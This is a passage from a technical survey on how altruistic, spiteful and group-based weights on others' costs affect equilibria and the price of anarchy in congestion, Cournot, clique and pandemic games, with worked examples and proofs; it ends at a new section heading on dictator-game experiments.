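Cost sharing is the most extreme case. Suppose ten households split the $20,000 cost of a well equally, although another well would cost only $1,000. Each pays $2,000. A household that leaves for the cheap well pays $1,000 and saves $1,000, but the other nine then pay $2,000 more between them. If each household gives the others' costs a weight of r = 1/2, their loss cancels its saving, so nobody has a reason to leave. The households are paying 20 times what they need to. Selfish households would stay only if the shared well cost at most 10 times as much as the cheap one.

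The bound for the best equilibrium also improves here as r increases. With n players, the price of stability is at most (1 − r)H + r, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten players, this bound falls from 2.93 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 1.

In a utility game, players choose resources to earn a payoff, and the total value depends only on which resources are in use. Each player earns at least as much as they add to the total, and an extra resource adds less when more are already in use. For example, a town has two market pitches, each worth $100 a day when in use. Vendor A can use either pitch and always earns $100. Vendor B can use only pitch 1, and earns $100 there if A is elsewhere. If A is on pitch 1 and B stays at home, the total is $100, but it would be $200 if A used pitch 2 and B used pitch 1. Neither vendor can change either payoff by acting alone, so neither has a reason to act, whatever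 weight they put on the other's payoff.

Altruism does improve the guarantee when each player picks one resource and everyone has the same options, as in the example of ten drivers and two roads. At r = 1 every equilibrium is optimal, because if one road has too many users and another too few, moving a single player from the first to the second lowers the total cost.

Kleer and Schäfer proved a more general result. If every equilibrium in a class of congestion games with linear delays is optimal at r = 1, the price of anarchy for that class does not increase as r goes from 0 to 1. Series-parallel networks on which all players have the same origin and destination meet this condition. A common origin and destination is not enough, since Kleer and Schäfer built networks of that kind whose price of anarchy comes arbitrarily close to (5 + 4r)/(2 + r).

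The figure of 4/(3 + r) also assumes that players do not randomise. If m players each choose one of m identical machines at random, the expected social cost is 2m − 1, and the optimum is m. If one player commits to a machine while the others still choose at random, neither that player's expected cost nor the expected total changes. Random choice is therefore an equilibrium at every r, and its ratio is close to 2 when m is large.

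### Players with different weights

If weights in a linear game range from a lowest value s to a highest value t, Chen and colleagues' bound becomes

(5 + 2t + 2s)/(2 − t + 2s).

For a group that includes both selfish players and players with r = 1, the ratio is at most 7, compared with 2.5 and 3 for groups of one type. Chen and colleagues show that their limit can be reached, but their example has equal weights, so it doesn't show that a mixed group can reach 7. The limit for mixed groups is much lower in games where everyone picks one resource from the same list. If a share p of the players have r = 1 and the rest are selfish, the ratio is at most (4 − 2p)/(3 − p), which is 1.2 for an even split.

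These bounds apply only if an equilibrium exists. Hoefer and Skopalik's game with three egoists and one altruist has no equilibrium, because the second driver on a road raises the total delay there by 12, but the third raises it by only 11.

This cannot happen with linear delays. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that an equilibrium then exists for every mixture of weights from 0 to 1. A player with weight r perceives a road with delay ax and m other users as costing a(1 + (1 + r)m). Dividing by 1 + r leaves the player's ranking of routes unchanged and gives

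a·m + a/(1 + r).

The weight now appears only in a fixed personal charge for using the road. We can add up, over all roads, a times the number of pairs of players who share the road plus the personal charges of everyone using it. This sum falls whenever a player makes a move that lowers their own perceived cost. There are finitely many outcomes, so the moves must eventually stop at an equilibrium, but the number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

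When delays are nonlinear, whether an equilibrium exists depends on which strategies players can choose. If each player picks a single road and delays are convex, an equilibrium still exists. But a network with quadratic delays may have no equilibrium, even when all players have the same origin and destination. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network.

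Hoefer and Skopalik also asked how many egoists must become altruists to make the optimum stable. A fast algorithm finds this number when each player picks one road. On networks the problem is NP-hard even for three players with linear delays, because deciding whether the number is zero is already hard.

### Announced routes and joint moves

The three altruists on the long routes have the right goal, but each takes the others' current routes as given. Two recent papers change this assumption.

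Bilò and Vinci (2024), in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, suppose that everyone knows a recommended route for each player. Players still pay the delays that actually occur. But when they consider the harm they do, they count the delay they would cause if all the others followed their recommendations. If the recommended routes are optimal, the price of anarchy for r between 0 and 1 becomes

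(5 − 2r)/(2 + r).

This is 1.6 at r = 1/2, instead of 2.8, and exactly 1 at r = 1. In the three-player game, the recommended routes are the short ones. Player 1's long route costs 9 and would add 5 to the others' recommended trips, for a perceived cost of 14. The short route costs 8 and would add nothing, so player 1 leaves the long route at once.

The proof for r = 1 is shorter than the one above. On a road with delay x, let y be the number of players whose recommended route uses it. Adding up the no-gain conditions gives

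sum of x(x + y) ≤ sum of y(x + y).

The mixed terms cancel, so the sum of x² is at most the sum of y². The equilibrium therefore costs no more than the recommended outcome. The guarantee gets worse again with larger weights, and above r = 2.5 it is worse than for selfish players.

Finding the optimal routes to recommend in a large congestion game is hard, but Bilò and Vinci show that approximately optimal routes still give a guarantee. If the recommended routes cost 10% more than the optimum, the guarantee is 10% weaker.

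*Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) lets any group of up to k players switch together if this lowers the social cost, which includes the costs of players outside the group. In the three-player game, two players switching together are enough to lower the total from 27 to 21. An equilibrium always exists, because no group can improve on the social optimum.

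For a given number of players, Ferguson and colleagues use linear programming to compute upper and lower bounds on the price of anarchy. For the kinds of delay they plot, the bounds coincide, and the price of anarchy falls steadily as k grows. They point out that if players decide alone, even the best rule for weighing costs leaves a price of anarchy of about 2.01, so some of the loss comes from deciding alone and no choice of r can remove it.

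Small groups do little in a large population, however. Suppose 100 players play the three-player game in every possible trio at once, and each must choose short routes everywhere or long routes everywhere. Each short route has an added fixed delay of 0.07. If everyone is on the long routes and two players switch together, they save 6 in each of the 98 trios that contain them both, or 588 in total. But each also incurs the fixed delay in 4,851 trios, which adds about 679 for the pair. They therefore don't switch, and the social cost remains 2.93 times the optimum. With more players the fixed delay can be smaller, and for any fixed group size the worst-case ratio returns to 3.

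## Following a single game as the weight rises

With linear delays, the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 at r = 1, but the two figures come from different games. The three-player game attains 2.5 with a delay of x on the bridges, and 3 with a delay of 2x. In the first version, selfish players stuck on the long routes stay there if r rises to 1. In the second, players can get stuck only at r = 1. We have to hold a given game fixed and change only r to find out which version it resembles, because a worst case over the whole class does not show this.

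What Milchtaich calls a global comparison compares any equilibrium at one weight with any equilibrium at a higher weight. A local comparison starts at a particular equilibrium and follows it as everyone's weight gradually rises. The two can give different answers.

If only one person had a choice, altruism could not backfire in either sense. In *On pure altruism*, Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) even define one giver as more altruistic than another if the recipient would always prefer the first giver's choices. They leave out situations in which both sides choose, where altruism can backfire because each player also reacts to how altruism changes the other's choices.

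### Two firms with two equilibria

Milchtaich gives the example of two identical firms that produce at no cost. Each chooses a quantity, q₁ or q₂, and the total Q determines the price:

P(Q) = 1 / [(Q + 0.4) × ln(Q + 1.4)]^1.5.

Economists call this a Cournot duopoly. A firm with weight r maximises its own profit plus r times its rival's. For firm 1, this sum is (q₁ + r·q₂) × P(Q).

Firm 2's reaction curve plots its best quantity against firm 1's quantity, which is on the horizontal axis. Since the firms are identical, they are in equilibrium at equal quantities wherever this curve crosses the 45-degree line. In this market the curve slopes upwards, and for r near 0 it crosses the line twice.

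The equilibrium at the lower crossing is stable because the curve is flatter than the line there. If one selfish firm produced slightly more than its equilibrium quantity, the other's best response would be to exceed its own by only about 0.9 times as much, and the disturbance would die out as the firms kept adjusting. At the upper crossing the curve is steeper than the line, so the response is about 1.07 times the disturbance, which therefore grows, making this equilibrium unstable.

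Both equilibria still exist at r = 0.05, but the firms' profits have moved in opposite directions.

| Weight r | Stable: output per firm | Stable: profit per firm | Unstable: output per firm | Unstable: profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.74 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.268 | 13.41 | 0.015 |

A higher weight lowers the reaction curve, because each firm now counts the profit its rival loses when the firm produces more. Lowering the curve can move its crossing with the 45-degree line down or up, depending on the curve's slope. For example, the line y = 6 + x/2 crosses the 45-degree line at 12, and lowering it by 1 moves the crossing down to 10. The steeper line y = 1.5x − 6 also crosses at 12, but lowering it by 1 moves the crossing up to 14.

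The unstable equilibrium is a tipping point. Two selfish firms that keep adjusting to each other drift down to 1.25 if they both start below 3.89, and keep increasing their output if they both start above it. At r = 0.05 the tipping point is 13.41, so the firms reach the good equilibrium from a much wider range of starting points. Above r = 1/3 there is no tipping point. Altruism lowers profits at the unstable equilibrium, but firms are unlikely to stay there.

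The paradox also occurs only in unusual markets. Milchtaich proved that it cannot occur between two identical firms if each extra unit of total output adds less to their total revenue than the one before. With a price of 100 − Q, for example, each firm's profit is 10,000(1 + r)/(3 + r)², which rises from 1,111 at r = 0 to 1,250 at r = 1. Two spiteful firms therefore earn less than two selfish ones, although a spiteful firm facing a selfish one is still likely to earn more than its rival, as can happen in contests.

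### What stability guarantees

Milchtaich's general definition of stability does not need a graph. Suppose everyone in a symmetric game uses strategy y, and the players switch one at a time to a nearby strategy x. Then y is stable if the switchers lose on average for every nearby x, and "definitely unstable" if they gain on average for every nearby x. When strategies are quantities, this is essentially the same as the 45-degree line test.

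Now let everyone's weight rise together, and follow one equilibrium as it moves. Milchtaich proved that if the equilibrium is stable all the way, each player's material payoff rises, and if it is definitely unstable all the way, each player's material payoff falls. For two players who each choose a quantity q, the payoff of each changes at the rate

(1 − r) × S × (dq/dr)².

Here dq/dr is the rate at which the equilibrium quantity changes with r. S measures how quickly a player's gain from producing slightly more shrinks as both players produce more. The square is never negative, so the direction depends on the sign of S. S is positive at stable equilibria and negative at definitely unstable ones.

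In another example, each member of a large population decides how much of one unit to contribute to a public good. When the average contribution is y, one more unit is worth 1.5 + y to the population as a whole. A person with weight r gains by contributing if r(1.5 + y) > 1. People are indifferent at y = 0.5 when r = 0.5, and at about y = 0.17 when r = 0.6, so contributions at this equilibrium fall as altruism rises. But this equilibrium is also a tipping point. Above it everyone wants to contribute more, and the more altruistic population reaches it at a much lower average contribution.

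Altruism can also do harm at equilibria that are not tipping points, because some equilibria are neither stable nor definitely unstable, and at these it can either help or harm. In one variant of rock–scissors–paper, the equilibrium payoff falls from 0.069 at r = 0 to 0.062 at r = 0.2. Yet a large population in which more successful strategies gradually spread would settle at this equilibrium. So the claim that altruism does harm only at unstable equilibria holds under Milchtaich's definition of stability, but not for every process by which people might adjust. The claim is safer for natural selection among relatives, because a strategy that no mutant can invade is always stable by his definition.

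### A short proof for congestion games

In congestion games, selfish players behave as if they were jointly minimising the potential Φ. For each road, Φ adds up the delay with one user, with two users, and so on up to the actual number. Players with weight r instead minimise (1 − r)Φ + rC, where C is the social cost.

Let x be the outcome that minimises this quantity at weight r, and let y be the outcome that minimises it at a higher weight s, which is at most 1. Each is at least as good as the other by its own measure:

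(1 − r)Φ(x) + rC(x) ≤ (1 − r)Φ(y) + rC(y)

(1 − s)Φ(y) + sC(y) ≤ (1 − s)Φ(x) + sC(x)

If we multiply the first line by 1 − s and the second by 1 − r and add them, the Φ terms cancel. This leaves (s − r)C(y) ≤ (s − r)C(x), so C(y) ≤ C(x).

The outcome with the lowest potential therefore never gets worse as r rises, even when r starts below zero. The proof does not apply to any other equilibria the game may have.

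Milchtaich gives an example with two players and four resources. Each player needs either resource A alone or any two of B, C and D. With n users, A costs each of them n + 9, B costs n + 2.5, and C and D cost 2n + 1 each. The lowest social cost is 15, reached when one player uses B and C and the other uses B and D. This is an equilibrium at every r from 0 to 1.

In a worse outcome, one player uses A at a cost of 10 and the other uses C and D at a cost of 6. The player on A could save 1.5 by switching to B and C, but this would cost the other player 2, so the player on A stays if r is at least 0.75. The good equilibrium is unchanged, but there is now a second one with a social cost of 16.

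Milchtaich's condition for ruling this out is flow monotonicity. For any two outcomes in which some resource has a different number of users, a single player must be able to switch from the first outcome while keeping every resource's number of users within the range set by the two outcomes. The example fails this condition because C and D have one user each in both outcomes, but any switch by one player changes the number on at least one of them.

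If a game meets the condition, every equilibrium has the lowest potential. The short proof then applies to all of them, provided that each extra user adds at least as much to a resource's total cost as the one before. As the weight r rises from 0 to 1, no equilibrium has a higher cost than any equilibrium at a lower weight, and at r = 1 every equilibrium is optimal.

When all players have the same origin and destination, the road map alone guarantees this if every route contains a road that no other route uses, as with parallel roads. The guarantee also holds for networks of this kind joined end to end, and for the classic network of Braess's paradox, which has four roads and a link.

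Series-parallel networks do not always qualify. Suppose two players must either cross two stages or take a bypass. Each stage has one road that costs n² and another that costs 3n, and the bypass costs 5n, where n is the number of players using the road. If each player takes one road of each kind and they share none, each has a cost of 4 and the social cost is 8. The social cost would be 7 if one player took both n² roads and the other took the bypass. But neither can lower the total by moving alone, so even players with r = 1 may stay where they are. Kleer and Schäfer's guarantee for series-parallel networks still holds because it covers only linear delays.

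### Players who can split their traffic

Milchtaich also studied players who each control a quantity of traffic and may divide it among routes, as a haulage firm can with its lorries. With linear delays, the social cost at equilibrium has a single value for each r from −1 to 1, and it never rises as r increases. For these games, the local and global comparisons agree.

In one example, three firms each send one unit of traffic by a short path or a long one. At r = −1 they send 71% by the short path, and the social cost is 11.45. Selfish firms send 90% that way, and the social cost is 9.69. From r = 1/3 upwards the firms use only the short paths, which minimises the social cost at 9.

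Part of this result also holds for steeper delays. If delays grow no faster than the cube of the traffic and every firm uses all its routes, the social cost never rises as we follow an equilibrium from r = 0 towards r = 1. The two firms in the Cournot market also play a game of this kind, since each divides its capacity between production and idleness. Their profits can fall because their price curve violates the condition on delays.

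With a continuum of small drivers, if total delay on each road rises ever faster with traffic, the traffic pattern that minimises the potential is the only equilibrium. Milchtaich's earlier result that raising r for all drivers together never makes such traffic worse therefore follows from the short proof.

### A pandemic game in which altruists stay apart

*Individual Altruism Cannot Overcome Congestion Effects in a Global Pandemic Game* (Brown, Collins and colleagues, 2021) also studies a continuum of players, but in its model altruists can do far worse than selfish people. Each person chooses one of many identical places to live during an epidemic. If a share x of the population lives in a place, everyone there bears an isolation cost of C/x, where C is a constant, and is infected with probability p(x), which rises with x.

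An equilibrium is stable here if the perceived cost of a place rises with its population, so that a small group that moved would regret it. For selfish people, the worst stable equilibrium costs at most 3/C + R₀ times the optimum, where R₀ measures how easily the disease spreads. For people with r = 1, this ratio has no upper limit, because they can be in a stable equilibrium while spread over any number of places.

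The reason is that the total isolation cost of a place with population x is x × C/x = C, whatever its size. Moving from one place to another leaves the combined isolation cost unchanged, so an altruist sees no benefit in seeking company. Emptying a place would reduce the total by C, but nobody can do that alone. If C = 0.1, a population spread over 1,000 places has a total isolation cost of 100, while gathering everyone in one place would bring the total cost to at most 1.1, even if everyone fell ill.

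This doesn't contradict Milchtaich's theorem for a continuum of players, which assumes that costs rise with the number of users and that the social cost changes smoothly. Here the isolation cost falls as a place fills up, and the social cost jumps by C when someone settles in an empty place. The scattered population is also consistent with Milchtaich's general result that under complete altruism (r = 1), a stable outcome need only be better than the outcomes close to it.

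Brown and colleagues compare only r = 0 and r = 1, but the formula for perceived cost also covers the weights in between. A person with weight r perceives the cost of an inhabited place as

(1 − r)C/x + p(x) + r·x·p′(x).

If r is below 1, the first term grows without bound as a place empties, so there is a maximum number of inhabited places in a stable equilibrium. This maximum grows without bound as r approaches 1. An even spread over 20 places, for example, has the same social cost at every r, so altruism doesn't make that equilibrium worse. Altruism does harm because new, more scattered equilibria become stable as r rises, much as the second equilibrium appeared at r = 0.75 in the game with four resources.

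### When players do not know each other's weights

So far, the players have known one another's weights. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, drops this assumption for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows their own weight but has only a belief about the other's.

This would change nothing in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the required weight is 1/2 whatever the other player does. In other versions, the cost and the benefit of cooperating depend on the other player's choice. Suppose that two cooperators get a payoff of 1 each and two defectors get 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −2. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 1 and gives the other player 3, which takes a weight of 1/3. Cooperating with a defector costs 2 and gives 2, which takes a weight of 1. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q cooperates if their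 own weight is at least the expected cost divided by the expected benefit, or

(2 − q)/(2 + q).

Suppose people's weights are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. If people expect nobody to cooperate, the weight required to cooperate is 1, and practically nobody does. If they expect everyone to cooperate, the required weight is 1/3, and everyone does. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, even though people's weights are the same in both cases.

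If two players know that both their weights lie between 1/3 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The payoffs alone are therefore enough to produce this pair of outcomes, which Hashidate attributes to private information.

Of the two outcomes, only universal cooperation is stable by the test with the 45-degree line, at least when weights are spread evenly. If people expect a share q to cooperate, a share 3q/(2 + q) does. An expectation of 10% therefore leads to 14% cooperation, an expectation of 14% leads to 20%, and so on until nearly everyone cooperates.

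Beliefs have the opposite effect when a player gives up less by cooperating against a defector than against a cooperator. Suppose two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator nothing. A player needs a weight of at least 1 to cooperate against a cooperator but only 1/9 against a defector, so people who expect cooperation must be more altruistic to cooperate. Only one equilibrium has everyone following the same rule. If weights are spread evenly between 1/9 and 1, the 57% of people with weights above about 0.49 cooperate in that equilibrium.

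Hashidate also considers players who distrust their own beliefs and lean towards the worst case, and concludes that cooperation in this second game collapses when confidence falls below a certain level. This conflicts with the rule for the weight a player needs to cooperate. Players who lean towards the worst case expect a less altruistic opponent, who is less likely to cooperate, and in this game that lowers the weight they need. Doubt should therefore make cooperation more common here and less common in the first game. Hashidate's conclusion relies on a shortcut, described in the paper as an approximation, that leaves out how the opponent responds in equilibrium.

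## When players care only about their own group: theorems

In the theorems so far, each player has put the same weight on everybody else's cost. If the weight can instead differ from pair to pair, and rᵢⱼ is the weight that player i puts on player j's cost, player i minimises

cᵢ + the sum of rᵢⱼ × cⱼ over all other players j.

Group weights are a special case in which rᵢⱼ equals r_in if players i and j belong to the same group and r_out otherwise.

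In *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare*, Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019) studied the extreme case of r_in = 1 and r_out = 0, where players count the costs of their own group, or tribe, as fully as their own and ignore everyone else's. The price of tribalism is the price of anarchy for such players, taken over every game in the class and every way of dividing the players into tribes. Because these divisions include a single tribe of everybody and separate tribes of one, the price of tribalism can't be lower than the price of anarchy for players who all have r = 1 or for selfish players. In the games they studied, it is higher than both.

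| Game | Selfish | r = 1 for everyone | Tribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with linear delays | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Joining one of two cliques | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joining one of k cliques | k | k | 2k − 1 |
| Effort in relationships, additive rewards | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Effort in relationships, convex rewards | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In every row but the first, players earn payoffs instead of bearing costs, so the ratio is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium.

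### Two cliques

In the clique game, each person joins one of two cliques and benefits only from friends in the same clique. The total benefit is highest when everyone joins the same clique.

Suppose Ann and Bob belong to the red tribe, and Cat and Dan to the blue tribe. Ann and Bob are friends, as are Cat and Dan, and these friendships are worth 1 to each friend. Ann is also friends with Cat, and Bob with Dan, and these friendships are worth 2 to each friend. If the cliques follow the tribes, everyone earns 1 and the total is 4. If all four joined one clique, everyone would earn 3 and the total would be 12.

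Now suppose Ann considers leaving Bob to join Cat and Dan.

| | Change in payoff | Counted if Ann is selfish | Counted if r = 1 for all | Counted if Ann is tribal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 − 1 = +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bob | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cat | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's perceived gain | | +1 | +2 | 0 |

Ann would move if she were selfish or if she cared about everybody. If she cares only about her tribe, she gains nothing by moving. The other three are in the same position, so the split is an equilibrium, with a third of the best total. Ann is exactly indifferent here, but if the friendships across the tribes were worth 1.99, she would strictly prefer to stay, and the best total would still be 2.99 times the total under the split.

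The move ends one friendship and starts another, and each friendship benefits two people. A selfish player counts only her own benefit from each friendship, and a player with r = 1 counts both people's. In either case, the friendships that people miss in equilibrium are worth no more in total than the ones they have. If Ann is tribal, she counts both people's benefits from the friendship she would lose but only her own from the one she would gain, so the missed friendships can be worth twice as much as the existing ones.

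The proof that no equilibrium can be worse uses the same comparison. Let W be the total payoff in equilibrium and X the total value of the friendships that the split prevents. No player wants to switch cliques, so a player and their tribe would together lose at least as much from a switch as the player alone would gain. Summed over all players, the players' own losses are W, and their tribes' losses are at most W because they come from the same friendships. The gains sum to X. So X is at most 2W, and the best possible total, W + X, is at most 3W.

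The same steps work for less extreme weights. If r_in is at least r_out and r_out is above −1, the price of anarchy of the two-clique game is exactly

1 + (1 + r_in)/(1 + r_out).

This is 2 whenever the two weights are equal, however large they are. It is 2.25 for r_in = 0.5 and r_out = 0.2, and 3 for the tribal case. If people feel spite towards outsiders, with r_in = 1 and r_out = −0.5, it is 5. In this game, altruism makes the worst case worse only when people direct it unequally.

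### Effort in relationships

In the network contribution games, each person divides a limited amount of effort among several relationships, and both partners in a relationship earn the same reward from it. When rewards simply add up, selfish players always reach the optimum. Suppose a programmer with a free hour can help someone in another department, which is worth 2 to each of them, or a colleague in the same department, which is worth 1 to each. A selfish programmer helps the outsider, as does one with r = 1. A tribal programmer's department gets 2 either way, so helping the colleague is also an equilibrium, with a total reward of 2 instead of 4.

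If a relationship benefits two partners only when both put time into it, one person acting alone can rarely improve matters. The definition of equilibrium for these games therefore also rules out outcomes that any two partners would both want to leave. Even so, concern for fellow tribe members can block better matches. Suppose six people stand in a line, each with one hour to spend on a neighbour. The second and third would earn 1 each by working together, as would the fourth and fifth. But the third and fourth, who belong to the same tribe, work together for 0.51 each, and the second and fifth work with the people at the ends for 0.01 each. The total is 1.06 when it could be 4. The second would gladly switch to working with the third, but the third refuses because the switch would gain the third 0.49 and lose the fourth, a fellow tribe member, 0.51.

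### Roads

The result for linear delays comes from a similar conflict. Suppose a red driver and a blue driver share a road that takes 4 minutes per user. The red driver's alternative takes 2 minutes per user and already has one red and one blue driver on it.

| | Red driver stays | Red driver switches |
|---|---|---|
| The red driver | 8 | 6 |
| Blue driver on the first road | 8 | 4 |
| Red driver on the second road | 4 | 6 |
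| Blue driver on the second road | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 22 |

Switching saves the driver 2 minutes and cuts the four drivers' total time by 2 minutes, so both a selfish driver and one with r = 1 would switch. A tribal driver has no reason to switch, because the tribe's gains and losses are both 2 minutes.

Han and colleagues link many such choices in a tree, with one road at the top, two below it, four below those, and so on. A road's delay per user halves with each row down, except in the last row, where it doubles. Every driver chooses between a road and one of the two beneath it. With k rows of drivers, the cost is 4k in the equilibrium where everyone takes the upper road and k + 3 if everyone takes the lower one. The ratio is 3.1 for ten rows and 3.9 for a hundred.

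In every linear game, the equilibrium cost is at most 4 times the optimal cost. As in the proof for altruists, we add up the no-gain conditions and bound what remains on each road. If x players use the road in equilibrium and y in the optimum, this is at most (8/3)y² + (1/3)x². The equilibrium cost C is therefore at most 8/3 of the optimal cost plus C/3, and so at most 4 times the optimal cost. The published derivation mistakenly treats all users of a road as members of one tribe. For a road with two equilibrium users from different tribes and one user in the optimum, it gives 3 instead of the correct 4. The theorem still holds, because the bound for that road is also 4, and it holds for all other whole numbers x and y.

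### Concern that follows a social network

Two people who share a tribe with me also share one with each other, but two of my friends may be strangers. Ashlagi, Krysta and Tennenholtz introduced social context games in 2008 to cover relationships like friendship. In these games, each player's perceived cost depends on their own cost and the costs of their neighbours in a social network.

*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) lets each player give every other player's cost any weight from 0 to 1, and proves that the price of anarchy with linear delays is exactly 17/3, or about 5.67. The price of anarchy is still 17/3 when every weight is 0 or 1, any two players give each other's costs the same weight, and each player picks a single resource.

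Networks of friends can do worse than tribes because a player may have friends on the road they would join and none on the road they would leave. Suppose a driver and two strangers share a road that takes 7 minutes per user, so each spends 21 minutes. Three of the driver's friends are on a road that takes 3 minutes per user. Switching would cut the driver's trip to 12 minutes but add 3 minutes to each friend's, for a perceived cost of 21 minutes, the same as staying, so the driver stays. In a network, the three friends may not know each other, but if they formed a tribe, each would count the time that leaving would save the other two, which would make it harder to keep all three on their road in equilibrium.

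Bilò's bound assumes the worst on both sides. A player on a road with delay x saves at least x by leaving it. Joining a road with x users costs at most x + 1 for the player and another x for the people already there, or 2x + 1 in all. Adding this up over all players gives

sum of x² ≤ sum of y(2x + 1).

For whole numbers x and y, y(2x + 1) is at most (2/5)x² + (17/5)y². Three-fifths of the equilibrium cost is therefore at most 17/5 times the optimal cost, so the equilibrium cost is at most 17/3 times the optimal cost.

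The quantity 2x + 1 is also the whole increase in social cost that a player causes by using the road. Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, built a general method on this idea by replacing each player's cost with the increase in social cost that the player causes. Under a few conditions, mainly that no player's real cost exceeds this increase, a smoothness bound for the new game also holds for the original one, for any pairwise weights between 0 and 1. They used this method to show that the bound of 17/3 also holds for average costs over repeated play, which Bilò had left open.

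Friendship doesn't always raise the price of anarchy. Rahn and Schäfer studied a game in which each player chooses a machine for a job. A job's running time can vary arbitrarily between machines, and each machine runs its shortest jobs first. If the social cost is the sum of finishing times, the price of anarchy is 4 both for selfish players and for any pattern of friendships.

Bilò proved that a linear game always has an equilibrium if weights lie between 0 and 1 and each pair's concern is mutual, meaning rᵢⱼ = rⱼᵢ. Concern is mutual when all players share the same r_in and r_out. Without mutual concern, an equilibrium may not exist, and Bilò gave a three-player example.

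### Caring more for others than for oneself

These bounds depend on the weights being at most 1. Bilò notes that the price of anarchy is unbounded once players may care more about somebody else than about themselves. Suppose player 2 must use a road that takes 1 minute per user, and player 1 can share it or take a private road. With a weight of 9 on player 2, player 1 counts sharing as 2 + 9 = 11 minutes, 2 for their own trip and 9 for the minute they add to player 2's, and so will accept a private road that takes 11. The total is then 12 minutes instead of 4. With a weight of r, the private road can take 2 + r minutes and the ratio is (3 + r)/4, which grows without limit as r increases.

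The ratio still has a finite bound if the weights have any fixed cap. If no weight exceeds 2, for example, adding up the no-gain conditions as before shows that the ratio is at most about 11. There is no finite bound if weights can be arbitrarily large, or if some players ignore their own costs.

### Sharing costs and acting together

Tribal players care about the costs of others in their group, but each still decides alone. Han and colleagues consider this realistic for large political and religious groups, which rarely have a way to coordinate everyone's choices.

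In the four-person clique game, Ann and Bob could escape the bad equilibrium by deciding together to join Cat and Dan. They would stay together and gain 2 each. When each tribe acts as a single player, the ratio for two cliques falls from 3 to 2.

It doesn't fall to 1, because the tribes still don't coordinate with each other. Suppose Ann and Bob are red, Cat and Dan are blue, and a friendship is worth 1 to each friend if it crosses the tribes and nothing otherwise. If Ann is with Cat and Bob is with Dan, everyone earns 1, but in a single clique everyone would earn 2. The red pair can't raise its total above 2 by rearranging itself, and neither can the blue pair. In the effort games, coordination within the tribe doesn't help at all. In the programmer's game, for example, only the programmer has a choice to make.

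A group that acts as one player is called a coalition, and its formation can hurt everyone else. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler (2006), in *The Effect of Collusion in Congestion Games*, defined the price of collusion as the factor by which coalitions can raise the social cost from the equilibrium before they formed. They showed that it can be arbitrarily high but is at most two in some games where everyone picks from the same list of resources.

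Huang, in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, studied firms that can divide their traffic among routes with the same origin and destination. A merger of all the firms gives the optimum, but a merger of only some of them can raise the social cost. Huang proved that this never happens if delays are linear and the network is "well-designed", meaning that the optimal traffic on each road never falls as total traffic grows. If delays are not linear, a merger can raise the social cost even on three parallel roads, and with linear delays it can do so in the network of Braess's paradox, which is not well-designed.

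Players can also coordinate without sharing costs. In a strong equilibrium, no set of players can switch together and lower every member's cost. Each member is still selfish and would veto a plan that helped the group at their own expense, whereas a coalition would carry it out.

### Treating outsiders as all alike

Groups can also affect behaviour when every weight is zero. Psychologists have found that people tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. In a 1982 experiment by Park and Rothbart, women in each of three sororities saw their own sorority as more varied than women in the other two saw it. Weber's *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) builds this tendency into a game in which people from two groups meet in pairs. Everyone knows who their partner is and sees the traits that affect payoffs.

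In what Weber calls an outgroup homogeneity equilibrium, two conditions hold:

- Each player's action is the best one, given what the player expects their partner to do.
- Players expect a partner from their own group to do what that partner really does. They expect an outsider to act like the average member of the outsider's group, and this average includes members who are working with each other.

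Weber's main application is to two-person teams drawn from two departments. A worker who expects effort m from a teammate chooses effort (1 + tm)/c, where c measures how costly effort is and t how much the two efforts reinforce each other. Suppose t = 0.5 and each department has two able workers with c = 2 and one less able worker with c = 4. The able workers team up within their departments and each exert effort 0.667. The two less able workers form a team across departments.

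If these two correctly anticipated each other's effort, each would exert 0.286. But each expects the teammate to exert the average effort of the other department, which the able workers raise, and so exerts 0.319. Someone who assumed correct expectations would attribute the extra effort to concern for the teammate and estimate an r_out of 0.10. Conversely, if each department had one able worker and two less able ones, and the able workers formed the team across departments, they would exert 0.597, rather than 0.667 with correct expectations. The estimate would then be −0.08, which looks like spite, though the workers in both cases are selfish.

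Weber's paper is theoretical, but its model suggests several ways to tell the two explanations apart, such as changing other people's teams. If the able workers also formed teams across departments, the less able pair would keep the same partners and payoffs, so fixed weights predict no change in their effort. Weber's model predicts a fall, though in this example only from 0.319 to 0.316.

Giving people better information should have a larger effect. Less able workers who saw each other's individual records and relied on them should lower their effort to 0.286 if coarse expectations were the cause, but keep it at 0.319 if they really had a weight of 0.10. An experimenter could also ask them how much effort they expect from their teammate.

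The cleanest test is a decision in which the other person does nothing, such as dividing money with a stranger. Expectations about how outsiders will behave then can't matter. People with r_in above r_out should still favour their own group, while Weber's selfish players would keep all the money whoever the stranger was.

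## Weights measured in money-allocation experiments

Economists can directly measure the weight people put on others' payoffs by having them divide money with a stranger, a kind of decision that could also test Weber's model. They call this a dictator game because one player decides and the other only receives. A player is ahead if they have the higher payoff or, in games about costs, the lower cost.

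### A price for helping or harming

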